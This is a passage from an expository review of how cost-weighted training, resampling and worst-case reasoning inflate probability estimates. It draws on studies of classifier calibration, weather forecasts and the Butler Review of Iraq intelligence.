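A distorted estimate still works for some purposes. If the operator has time to inspect only the ten most suspicious parties, the inflating agent will pick the same ten as the accurate one, because multiplying all the odds by 19 doesn't change their order. Anyone who knows the multiplier can also divide it out. But the estimate misleads people who need the size of the number and don't know how it was changed, for instance when they compare the inflated risk of an intruder with an uninflated risk of a hardware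 fault.

### Comparing biases across all decisions

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021) turn part of this argument into a theorem about agents that misread evidence. *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning* defines one bias as more harmful than another if it leads to a lower average payoff in every possible decision problem. This standard is demanding because a single problem in which the "worse" bias did better would prevent a ranking.

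One of Frick and colleagues' examples is *partisan bias*, in which an agent multiplies the likelihood ratio of every piece of evidence by a number above 1, always in favour of the same conclusion. They have politics in mind, but the self-inflating network agent has the same bias. They prove that a larger multiplier is never better than a smaller one, in any decision and after any amount of evidence.

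An example with one piece of evidence and two possible actions shows why. Suppose the true probability is 10%, and one agent multiplies the odds by 4 and another by 19, which gives estimates of 31% and 68%. If the threshold for acting is between 10% and 31%, both agents choose the wrong action. If it is between 31% and 68%, only the agent with the larger multiplier does. There is no threshold at which only the agent with the smaller multiplier chooses wrongly.

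This is consistent with the tie between the accurate and inflating agents, because Frick and colleagues assume that an agent always takes the action with the best expected payoff according to its own beliefs. In the original decision, such an agent would apply a threshold of 0.05 to an already inflated estimate, so it would count its caution twice. The inflating agent avoids this by using a threshold of 0.5, which its own beliefs don't justify. The theorem therefore applies to a distorted belief that reaches someone who takes it at face value, not to one combined with a decision rule that corrects for it. Frick and colleagues also cite work in which a distortion can help agents that carry out their own plans unreliably.

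In their results about long-run learning, a smaller bias can do more damage than a larger one. Consider an agent that overreacts to all evidence equally, for instance by squaring every likelihood ratio. Its estimates are too extreme, but signs of danger and signs of safety still cancel out at the right point, so its chance of a wrong decision falls at the same exponential rate as an accurate agent's. An agent that overreacts only to signs of danger, even slightly, learns more slowly and eventually does worse in every decision than the agent that overreacts to everything. When each sign is right 80% of the time, an agent that gives signs of danger more than four times the weight of signs of safety ends up certain of danger whatever the truth is.

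Frick and colleagues show that an agent can learn faster if it is certain of a slightly wrong estimate of how reliable its evidence is than if it is unsure and considers several possibilities, including the correct one. A defender of biased beliefs could cite this result, but no agent does better on average than one that knows how reliable its evidence is.

### Perception for more than one task

Biologists and psychologists have a version of the many-goals argument about perception. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman holds that evolution tunes perception to whatever helps an animal survive, not to the world's true structure. Hoffman's *Interface theory of perception* describes simulations in which perception tuned to fitness routinely beat accurate perception.

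Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, noticed that the earlier simulations gave animals only one task. They give the example of a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty water. If the frog does nothing else, it may as well perceive very fresh and very salty pools as the same, since both kill its eggs. But suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water. If it can't tell fresh pools from salty ones, it can't tell which pools have the best food.

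In simulations by Berke and colleagues, a resource came in 11 amounts, and each agent perceived every amount as either red or green. The perception counted as accurate ("veridical") if all the amounts of one colour were smaller than all the amounts of the other. Agents chose among resources whose payoffs depended on the current task. Agents that earned higher payoffs had more offspring, with occasional mutations. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of tasks, each lasting 1,500 generations.

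Accurate perception became the most common kind in 8% of simulations with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The variety of tasks mattered more than their number. With just two tasks, accurate perception became the most common kind in every simulation when the payoffs hardly overlapped, and in 91% when they overlapped by about half.

The simulated agents couldn't change how they perceived a resource when the task changed. Berke and colleagues defend this assumption for human vision, where knowing about an illusion doesn't make it go away, but acknowledge that the assumption is controversial. If an agent could use a different distortion for each task, the pressure towards accuracy would disappear. It would also weaken if the agent could perceive more features than it had tasks, since each feature could then serve a single task. The agents also always knew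 the payoffs of the current task, which real animals often don't.

A bigger limitation for this question is that "accurate" here only requires perception to keep things in the right order. The inflating network agent does that perfectly, since turning 10% into 68% and 0.5% into 8% leaves the more dangerous party with the higher number. The simulations are good evidence that an agent with many goals shouldn't merge cases that one of those goals needs to distinguish, as an agent that stored only "block" or "let through" would. They provide no evidence about whether such an agent's probabilities would be calibrated.

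### World models in general agents

A third result, about artificial agents, does concern probabilities. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent has learned to achieve a wide range of goals, its behaviour contains an approximate *world model*, meaning the probability that each action will lead from one situation to another.

Their proof extracts those probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a maintenance robot might be able either to repair a machine through a series of steps or to fetch an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice indicates which is more likely to succeed. Repeating this with different pairs of goals narrows down the probabilities, much as offering someone bets at different odds can show how likely they think rain is.

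Let $P$ be the true probability of some transition and $\hat{P}$ the value recovered from the agent's choices. Let $n$ be the largest number of sub-goals in a goal that the agent can handle, and $\delta$ its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then

$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent can handle longer goals or fails less often. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average.

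The guarantee is weakest for rare events, where threat estimates matter most. One example is an agent that handles goals with up to 51 sub-goals and always has at least half the best possible chance of success.

| True probability | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14 percentage points |
| 1% | 2.8 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 0.9 percentage points |

For the event with a 1% probability, the recovered value could be anywhere from zero to 3.8%. To guarantee an error of at most half a percentage point, the agent would have to handle goals with almost 1,600 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent may not need to learn about some rare transitions at all.

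They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. Even if such an agent acts optimally, its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. This fits the many-goals argument, in which a system with a narrow job has little need for accurate beliefs.

The original theorem assumes the agent can see everything relevant about its surroundings, but an agent judging whether a stranger is hostile never can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to less general agents.

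Neither version shows that a general agent's stated or stored estimates are honest, because the method uses only the agent's behaviour. An agent that inflated its threat estimates but corrected for this perfectly in all its decisions would behave exactly like an accurate agent, and the method would recover the same accurate probabilities from both. An engineer who read 68% in the inflating agent's log would still be misled. Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that a model is encoded in behaviour, not that the agent uses it.

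### Estimates made for other people

Scientists, forecasters and intelligence analysts may not know how harmful different errors would be for the people who use their estimates. In the 1950s, Rudner and Jeffrey debated what experts in this position should do.

Rudner held that the decision to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be, and he saw such value judgements in ordinary statistical practice. A researcher who tests a hypothesis at the 5% level has chosen to tolerate some risk of error, and nothing in mathematics makes 5% the right choice. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had explicitly asked themselves this. He thought objectivity required scientists to state precisely which values they had relied on.

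Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities instead of verdicts, since no single verdict on a batch of vaccine would suit both children and pet monkeys. He rejected the compromise of applying the strictest standard that any user might need, because the verdict would then be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The only alternative he allowed was that scientists make a separate decision for each use.

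Like the strictest standard, an inflated threat estimate suits the user with the most to lose from a missed threat but makes everyone else too cautious. The problem is worse with a general scientific law, because it might affect an unlimited number of decisions.

Rudner objected that announcing a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about it. Jeffrey replied that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than any others, but he counted this objection among the weightiest to his view and admitted that it might be fatal. His view also faced practical difficulties, since no satisfactory theory explained how to get from evidence to a probability, and physics textbooks don't give a degree of confirmation for Maxwell's equations. More recently, Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* has defended Rudner's conclusion and developed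 his argument about probabilities, drawing on the difference between private and public decisions.

Rudner was right that reporting a probability involves decisions, such as when to stop collecting evidence, which model to trust and how finely to state the result. Higher stakes call for more care over these decisions, but they should move the estimate only when the reporting format forces a choice. If a forecaster whose best estimate is 15% may say only "10%" or "20%", they have to break the tie somehow, and might as well do it by comparing the harm each error would do. A finer scale reduces the need for this, which favours Jeffrey's solution even if it can't remove values entirely.

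### Overstated chances of rain

Weather forecasters do more or less what Jeffrey recommended when they publish a probability and let millions of people with different plans decide what to do about it. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, tested the accuracy of these probabilities at an American television channel and website. They collected 169,163 forecasts for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006 and compared them with the recorded weather.

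The Weather Channel's forecasts of a 40% to 90% chance of rain over the next few days were well calibrated, but its lower forecasts were not. It gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and rain fell on only 5.5% of those occasions. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23% and it rained 18% of the time. The gap was larger from April to September, when the average stated chance was 26% and it rained 18% of the time.

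The forecast's effect on users depends on how bad it would be for them to go unprotected compared with taking a needless precaution. Suppose someone is deciding whether to put up a tent for a party. At the stated 20% chance of rain, the tent is worthwhile if a soaking without it would be more than 4 times as bad as putting it up needlessly. At the true 5.5%, the soaking would have to be more than 17 times as bad. People whose ratio is between 4 and 17 will therefore put up a tent when it isn't worthwhile, while everyone else will make the same decision they would have made with the true figure. A test that included only people outside that range would not detect the error.

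An inflated rain forecast isn't even cautious for every user. The same 20% that keeps the party dry may lead a gardener to skip watering thirsty seedlings and lose them when the rain doesn't come. For the gardener, overestimating the chance of rain is the dangerous error. A forecaster can't make the forecast safer for the whole public by shifting it in either direction, because different errors harm different people.

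Bickel and Kim suggest that the overstatement came from how software set the probabilities, rather than from forecasters preferring an unexpected dry day to an unexpected wet one. Forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a computer then adjusted the underlying probabilities to fit. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, and the software seems to have treated all the dry values as nearly interchangeable.

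So this case is evidence about what happens once a distortion gets into a published number, not evidence that forecasters' fear of a miss distorted their beliefs. Users couldn't have corrected the distortion with a single multiplier, since the odds were about four times too high at 20% and roughly right from 40% upwards. Removing the forecasters wouldn't have helped either, because the forecasts for more than six days ahead, which they rarely adjusted, were much worse.

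### Worst-case intelligence about Iraq

In July 2004, a committee chaired by Lord Butler published its review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. It had examined the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for the government. According to the Arms Control Association, the JIC's assessments were the main basis for a dossier that the government published in September 2002 to support stronger action against Iraq.

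The Butler Review found that some of the assessments gave too little attention to alternative explanations. They also applied a different burden of proof to Iraq's own declarations, and so inclined towards "over-cautious or worst case estimates". The review noted that the analysts would have had in mind Iraq's past use of chemical weapons and its attempts to deceive United Nations inspectors. A good Bayesian would have treated that history as evidence and raised the probability of hidden weapons. But a special burden of proof also makes the estimate depend on how bad it would be to be fooled.

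Jeffrey's article helps explain what is wrong with worst-case estimates. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed that people who don't know the probabilities should choose the rule whose largest possible expected loss is smallest. He proved that, under weak conditions, this is equivalent to using Bayes' rule with the least favourable starting probabilities. A person who plans for the worst case therefore acts like someone with a distorted belief. Jeffrey objected that such people assume nature is arranged to frustrate their wishes, and since their wishes differ, they can't all be right. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when.

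A worst-case estimate of Iraq's weapons could have been suitable for one decision and disastrous for another. An officer deciding whether to issue soldiers with protective suits should act on a small chance of a chemical attack, because unused suits do little harm. A government that invades on a false alarm starts an unnecessary war, so it should apply a much higher threshold to the same probability. If analysts have already raised the probability to suit the officer, the government will start with too high an estimate.

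According to RFE/RL (2004), the review found that the dossier then presented the estimates to the public without vital warnings about the limits of the intelligence. The review also criticised the prominent claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes. PBS (2004) quotes the review's judgement that the dossier may have led readers to believe there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was.

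More than a year after the fall of Saddam Hussein, nobody had found such weapons. This alone doesn't prove that the estimates were too high, since an event with an 80% probability fails to happen one time in five. What Butler's committee found in the assessments is better evidence. According to the Acronym Institute's summary, the committee found no deliberate distortion by politicians. Analysts who leaned towards the worst case and editors who cut the caveats could together overstate a threat without anyone intending to deceive.

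## How does cost-weighted training change predicted probabilities?

Cost-weighted training usually makes a model overstate the probability of the outcome its designers most want it to catch. Engineers multiply the training penalty for errors on one class of examples, such as hostile parties, by a weight that reflects how harmful those errors are. In theory, this multiplies the model's odds for that class by the same weight. A network agent trained with a weight of 19 on hostile parties would become the inflating agent, putting 68% on a party with a 10% chance of being hostile. Some real models closely match this theory, while others barely respond to the weights.

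### How a model learns a probability

A *classifier* is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as hostile and harmless. Many classifiers give each case a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty, or *loss*, that depends on the score and the true class. A common loss is *log loss*, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true class. A classifier that gives a party a 10% chance of being hostile has a loss of 2.30 if the party is hostile and 0.11 if it is harmless.

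The training data contain outcomes but no probabilities. Of the 550 parties that asked for credentials, 55 were hostile and 495 were harmless, and the model can't tell them apart. If it gives them all the score $a$, its average loss is

$$-0.1\ln a - 0.9\ln(1-a)$$

This comes to 0.35 for a score of 5%, 0.33 for 10% and 1.06 for 68%, and it is lowest at exactly 10%. The model can therefore reach the right probability just by reducing its loss. A loss is *strictly proper* if its expected value is lowest only at the true probability. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, the log loss and the squared penalty described earlier are both strictly proper, and neural networks often train on the log loss, called "cross-entropy" in that setting.

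### What a weight does to the odds

Now suppose engineers multiply the loss on every hostile party by $w$. For parties whose true probability of hostility is $p$, the average loss becomes

$$-wp\ln a-(1-p)\ln(1-a)$$

At the lowest point the slope is zero, so $wp/a=(1-p)/(1-a)$. Solving for $a$ gives the best score:

$$a=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

This score corresponds to odds of $w$ times the true odds. Counting gives the same answer. With a weight of 19, the 55 hostile parties count as 1,045, and adding the 495 harmless ones gives a weighted total of 1,540, of which 1,045 is 68%. The model has learned the correct probability for an imaginary population with 19 times as many hostile parties, so the result doesn't depend on using log loss. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) proves it for any strictly proper loss with a smooth slope.

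| True probability | Score with a weight of 9 | Score with a weight of 19 | Score with a weight of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 8% | 16% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 68% | 92% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Engineers often choose weights that give both classes the same total influence. If 1% of parties are hostile, the hostile class needs a weight of 99, and a party that is no more suspicious than average then gets a score of 50%. This weight depends on how rare hostile parties are, which may have little to do with how much harm they do.

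Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out much of the early theory. He started from the threshold: if a classifier acts whenever its score exceeds $p_0$, how should engineers change the training data so that it acts at a true probability of $p^*$ instead? His answer was to multiply the number of harmless examples, or their weight, by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

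For a classifier that acts at 50%, the second fraction is 1. To make it act at 5%, engineers would multiply the number of harmless examples by 1/19, which has the same effect as weighting the hostile ones by 19. Leo Breiman and colleagues used this simpler version in 1984, and Elkan proved the general one. But he advised most engineers to leave the training data alone and take the costs into account when making decisions.

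### A test on chest X-rays

Anyone who knows the weight can reverse the formula and recover the true probability from the score:

$$p=\frac{a}{a+w(1-a)}$$

With a weight of 99, a score of 50% converts back to a probability of 1%. Caplin and colleagues tested both formulas on a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. An earlier team had trained a well-known version of this network with a weight of about 99 because fewer than 2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia.

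Caplin and colleagues used 112,120 X-rays. They gave images with pneumonia 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99 of the total weight and images without it the rest, which corresponds to $w$ values of 1, 9 and 99. For each weighting, they trained 400 networks and averaged the scores each image received from 80 networks that had not trained on it. They then sorted the images into ten groups by score and compared each group's average score with the share of its images labeled as pneumonia.

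The scores matched the observed rates well with equal weights. They were too high with a weight of 9 and much too high with a weight of 99, by about as much as the formula predicts. Applying the inverse formula brought them close to the observed rates again.

Caplin and colleagues judged the fit from graphs and reported no numerical measure of error. They think averaging 80 networks probably improved the fit, since a single deep network is often overconfident even without cost weighting. Software assigned the labels, so the corrected scores match the labelled rate of pneumonia, which may differ from the true rate.

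### An accurate belief, misreported?

Caplin and colleagues explain their result by modelling the network as a decision-maker that receives a signal from each image, forms a belief by Bayes' rule and reports the score that minimises its expected loss. With equal weights, that score is the probability it believes. If it believes that the probability of pneumonia is 1%, and the loss on pneumonia images is weighted 99 times as heavily as the loss on other images, it reports 50%.

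They call a set of scores *loss-calibrated* if replacing every instance of one score with another would never reduce the loss. They prove that scores are loss-calibrated exactly when a decision-maker of this kind could have produced them. The X-ray scores were very close to loss-calibrated at all three weights, so the network behaved as if it held accurate beliefs and misreported them because of the penalty.

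The words "as if" matter because Caplin and colleagues looked only at the network's scores and didn't search inside it for a separate, accurate estimate. One could equally describe the network as believing the inflated figure and reporting it faithfully, since the scores would be identical. McKay and Efferson found the same ambiguity in human behaviour.

The experiment shows that the weights didn't destroy the information needed for an accurate probability. If they had distorted the network's assessments irregularly, a formula containing only the weight couldn't have corrected them.

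Whether such a model has a biased belief therefore depends on whether its raw or corrected score counts as its threat estimate. The raw score departs systematically from what the evidence supports, so the belief is biased if the raw score is the estimate. If the corrected score is the estimate, the belief is unbiased and the raw score is a distorted report of it. "Biased score" is the safer description because it is correct in both cases, and a doctor who takes a raw score of 50% literally will be misled either way.

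Even on the more favourable reading, "accurate" means only that the beliefs are calibrated. Networks trained with different cost weights might learn to use different features of the images, and some might separate sick patients from healthy ones better than others, yet all could pass the calibration test. In 2000 the computer scientist Foster Provost asked whether weighting changes what a model learns or only how it converts what it has learned into outputs. Caplin and colleagues still describe this as an open question.

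### Copying and discarding examples

Many engineers *resample* the training data instead of weighting the loss. *Random oversampling* copies examples of the rare class, and *random undersampling* discards examples of the common class. SMOTE creates artificial rare examples by blending pairs of similar real ones.

Including each hostile party 19 times has the same effect on the total loss as giving it a weight of 19, so oversampling should inflate the odds by the same factor. Keeping only one in 19 harmless parties should do the same, although the model then has less data to learn from. Caplin and colleagues show that their inverse formula is equivalent to a correction that Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived in 2015 for undersampled data.

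Medical researchers often resample because the diseases they want to predict are rare. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) examines how resampling affects *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method that adds up the evidence from each measurement. Its models estimated the probability that an ovarian tumour was malignant from the patient's age, the tumour's size and the number of small growths on it.

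The training data contained 518 malignant tumours among 2,695 patients, so balancing the two classes should multiply the predicted odds of malignancy by 4.2. In the test patients, the resampled models overstated the odds by a factor of between 3.7 and 4.5, depending on the method. The models trained on the original data were accurate on average and ranked malignant tumours above benign ones just as well.

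van den Goorbergh and colleagues also ran simulations, with 2,000 repetitions for each of 24 combinations of sample size, number of measurements and disease frequency. The results again match the formula.

| Share of people with the disease | Inflation of the odds predicted by the formula | Typical inflation after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times | at least 2 times |
| 10% | 9 times | at least 8 times |
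| 1% | 99 times | at least 90 times |

Lowering all the log-odds by the same amount removed the overestimate in nearly every simulation. The exception was a model that used 24 measurements and had only about 50 patients to train on after undersampling.

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended this work to six algorithms in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. When 20% of the simulated patients had the disease, almost every kind of resampling made the models overestimate risk. Two of the algorithms rebalance the data internally. Even without any other resampling, they overstated the odds by a factor of about 3.6, compared with the 4 that the formula gives.

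Resampling also caused errors that the formula doesn't describe. When only 2% of patients had the disease, oversampling made many models' estimates far too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A model trained on dozens of copies of the same few patients can overfit, treating their peculiarities as signs of disease. Dividing all the odds by one number corrects the average risk but leaves the estimates too extreme, so Carriero and colleagues often couldn't restore good calibration afterwards.

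They then tried the same methods on the records of 34,098 intensive-care patients in Boston, about 17% of whom died within 90 days. Every model trained with rebalancing overestimated the risk of death. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) also found very poor calibration after resampling data from a large stroke trial. A correction formula generally improved calibration without making the models worse at ranking patients by risk.

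### Resampling and weights in tree ensembles

The researchers in these medical studies changed the data but not the loss. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) compared changing the data with changing the loss in *tree ensembles*, which combine many decision trees. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort each case into a final group, called a leaf. Liu used random forests, which average 120 separately grown trees, and gradient boosting, which adds trees over 200 rounds, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

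Liu ran the comparison on five public datasets, in which the rare class made up 1.4% to 35% of cases, and repeated every test with ten random seeds. To measure calibration error, Liu sorted the predictions into ten bands and averaged the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies, weighting each band by its number of cases. The table gives this error in percentage points, with separate columns for two of the datasets.

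| Treatment | All five datasets | Adult (24% rare) | Yeast (1.4% rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Class weights | 5.8 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| SMOTE | 6.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Random oversampling | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Random undersampling | 18.6 | 12.3 | 39.5 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

All three kinds of resampling made calibration significantly worse, but only undersampling made it much worse. Liu attributes the 39.5-point error on the yeast data mainly to undersampling leaving only about 50 training examples. As a check, Liu trained a forest on another random sample of the same size and got an error of 39.7 points.

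But that sample was also balanced between the two classes, so the check can't separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the changed proportions. Balancing the classes would move a prediction at the 1.4% base rate to 50%, an error of nearly 49 points, so the changed proportions could account for the whole error.

The last two rows of the table involve *recalibration*, which corrects a trained model by mapping its scores to observed frequencies. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve to cases the model didn't train on, while *isotonic regression* fits any curve that never falls. Either method brought the SMOTE models' error well below that of the untreated models.

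Part of this improvement had nothing to do with SMOTE. Gradient boosting was poorly calibrated even on the original data, with an error of 8.2 points compared with 2.3 for the forests, and recalibration will have corrected some of that error too. Liu concludes that recalibration also repairs the harm from undersampling, but tested it only on the SMOTE models. Recalibration also lowered the chance that a model ranked a random rare case above a random common one, from 86.7% with SMOTE alone to 84.8% after Platt scaling, partly because it used up 30% of the training data.

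### Why the class weights did so little

On the yeast data, which needed a weight of about 70, class weights increased the error by only 0.1 points. If the weighting formula had held in these models, class weights would have done about as much damage as undersampling. Liu infers that altering the data, not rebalancing the loss, causes the harm, and recommends class weights to engineers who want calibrated probabilities.

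The X-ray results contradict this as a general rule, because Caplin and colleagues changed only the loss and still got badly inflated scores. More likely, Liu's models fitted their training data too closely for the weights to matter. The formula leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged whatever the weight. It inflates a score only when the model can't fully distinguish hostile cases from harmless ones and so assigns a probability between 0 and 1.

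Liu let the trees in the forests grow until every leaf contained training examples of only one class. If all the examples in a leaf are hostile, the leaf's estimate is 100% whether the weight is 1 or 70. The weights can still affect which questions are used in a tree, but Elkan argued that changing the class balance has little effect on this, and proved that it has none under one particular rule for choosing questions. Liu didn't test this explanation. A simple test would be to repeat the experiment with shallower trees, whose leaves contain both classes.

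Gradient boosting can reach the same state in a different way. In *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation* (2007), Mease, Wyner and Buja trained two boosting algorithms on 1,000 simulated points whose true probabilities covered the range from 0 to 1. After 5 rounds, the estimates were reasonably accurate. After 800 rounds, one of the algorithms put nearly every estimate above 90% or below 10%, though it still classified most points correctly. Mease and colleagues explain that enough trees can completely separate the two classes in the training data, after which the estimates drift towards 0 and 1.

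Liu's results for classification also suggest that the weights had little effect overall. The F1 score, which rises when a model catches more rare cases and falls when it raises more false alarms, increased only from 0.530 to 0.533 with class weights. The models stayed calibrated because the weights barely changed them, so an engineer who had added the weights to make a model more cautious would have made it only slightly more so.

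Carriero and colleagues found a similar exception. In their simulations, random forests often stayed well calibrated after random oversampling, perhaps because copies of a patient end up in a leaf that already contained only patients with the disease. But the exception is not reliable, because random forests with random oversampling overestimated the risk of death in the intensive-care data.

### Weights that fade in large networks

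Large neural networks can also fit every training example. Once a network gives each hostile example a score near 100%, its loss on those examples is close to zero, and multiplying it by 99 makes little difference. In experiments reported in 2019, Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that weights changed a network's predictions early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. Some techniques that limit how closely a network fits its data, such as a penalty on large parameters, partly restored the effect.

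The effect doesn't have to fade in a large network. In the X-ray experiment, a network with 121 layers kept almost all of it at a weight of 99. Caplin and colleagues used the loss on a separate set of images to decide when to stop training, which probably prevented the networks from memorising their examples. Whether the effect fades seems to depend more on how closely a network fits its training data than on its size.

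Engineers therefore can't reliably infer how inflated the scores are from the weight in the training code. Suppose they train the network agent with a weight of 19, the effect fades, and they then apply the inverse formula. The agent's score for a party that asks for credentials is already correct at 10%, and the formula reduces it to 0.6%, so the agent now underestimates the threat.

Something similar may have happened when Liu applied an inverse formula to the gradient-boosting models after SMOTE. Their average error rose slightly, from 9.0 to 9.6 points, and on the adult data it more than doubled, from 3.5 to 8.2. Liu's explanation is that SMOTE's artificial examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is, and a formula based only on frequency can't reverse the first change. But SMOTE had added less than one point to these models' error, so there may have been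 very little inflation to remove. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 2.6 points, because it estimates the inflation from observed outcomes and doesn't depend on the weights or copies having had their full effect.

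## Does cost-weighted training lead to better decisions than moving the threshold?

Cost-weighted training usually does not lead to better decisions than moving the threshold. In most direct comparisons, training a model without cost weights and setting the threshold afterwards worked at least as well. Weights are most likely to help a model that is too simple to estimate every probability accurately.

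Intuitively, weighting should help because no model learns everything in its training data. If engineers give more weight to the errors that matter, the model should learn more about the cases where those errors happen. A network agent trained with a weight of 19 on hostile parties should become good at spotting attackers, while an unweighted one might learn useless distinctions instead.

### Choosing and learning

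*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) calls this intuition the "aligned learning premise" and argues that it treats two tasks as one. A classifier has to learn how likely each class is and then choose a score based on what it has learned. A cost weight gives the right incentive for choosing the score, because it multiplies the odds by the cost asymmetry. But it also changes how much the loss falls when the classifier learns something new.

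Suppose a network is trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays, with pneumonia images weighted 99 times as heavily as the others, and half the images in some group show pneumonia. If the network can't tell these images apart, the score that minimizes its loss is 99% for all of them. Now suppose it learns to split them into a group where 40% show pneumonia and a group where 60% do. The best scores become 98.5% and 99.3%. Because these are so close to 99%, the loss hardly falls, and training does little to strengthen that distinction.

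The formulas of Autor and colleagues show how widespread this effect is. Let $q$ be the probability of pneumonia that the network has reached so far, and use weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which are in the ratio 99 to 1 and average 1. A small gain in knowledge then reduces the loss by

$$\frac{0.0396}{0.02+1.96q}$$

times as much as it would without weights.

| Probability reached so far | Reward for learning a little more, compared with unweighted training |
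|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8 times |
| 1% | the same |
| 10% | 0.18 times |
| 50% | 0.04 times |
| 90% | 0.02 times |

Making both weights larger wouldn't help, because engineers would have to make each training step smaller to compensate. The weighted loss rewards learning more strongly than the unweighted loss does at very low probabilities, so Autor and colleagues accept that weights might work well on tasks where the first stages of learning are very easy.

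The theory alone doesn't establish that weighting does any harm. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the action threshold is 1%, so telling a 40% case from a 60% case changes no decision. The weighted loss reduces the reward for that distinction but keeps the reward for distinctions near 1%, which can change decisions.

### Weights of 99 to 1 on X-rays and photographs

Autor and colleagues tested the premise on chest X-rays and small photographs. Each of the 91,324 X-rays had one label, either a disease or "no finding", and they trained a 121-layer neural network on 70% of them. The photographs came from CIFAR, a standard collection, and for these they used a vision transformer that other researchers had already trained on a larger collection.

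In most comparisons, the researchers chose one class and gave it 99 times the weight of every other class. They trained half of the models on the weighted loss. They trained the other half without weights, then multiplied each model's probability for the chosen class by 99 and rescaled the results to add up to 1. They ran each procedure five times and judged both by the weighted loss, which only the first had used in training. They also measured *decision utility*, in which correctly identifying an image of the chosen class counts 99 times as much as any other correct answer.

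| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in decision utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | none |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | none |
| Every X-ray class, in proportion to its rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
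| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss than weighting in every case. In every case except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted models beat the best of the five weighted ones. These figures use the best point in each training run, judged on the test images, which makes both procedures look better than they are. But for pneumonia, the adjusted networks did better after every one of the 40 passes through the data.

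Decisions improved less, because changing a probability changes a decision only if the probability crosses a threshold. In the cat result, for example, the loss fell by more than a quarter, but the models already identified nearly every image correctly, so their decisions had little room to improve.

An engineer who trains without cost weights still needs to adjust the threshold. Autor and colleagues found that unweighted pneumonia scores did worse than weighted ones when left unadjusted. A hospital that removed the weights but kept its old threshold would therefore miss more cases of pneumonia.

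It is less clear why the weighted models did worse even on their own loss. Autor and colleagues think that weights flatten the loss surface, which makes useful features harder to find. This is plausible, since a feature that separates cases with a 40% probability from cases with a 60% probability may also help to separate 0.5% from 2%. But weights also make a model depend on fewer examples, so it will tend to pick up more of their peculiarities. About 0.3% of the X-rays in the training set showed pneumonia, or roughly 190 images, and a weight of 99 gave them nearly a quarter of the total weight. In CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the images are cats, the same weight gave the cats 92% of the total.

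Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise when every observation is equally noisy. They object that unweighted scores should then have outperformed weighted ones without any adjustment. That objection doesn't rule the explanation out, because unadjusted scores estimate the wrong quantity for a weighted loss and would probably perform worse however precise they were.

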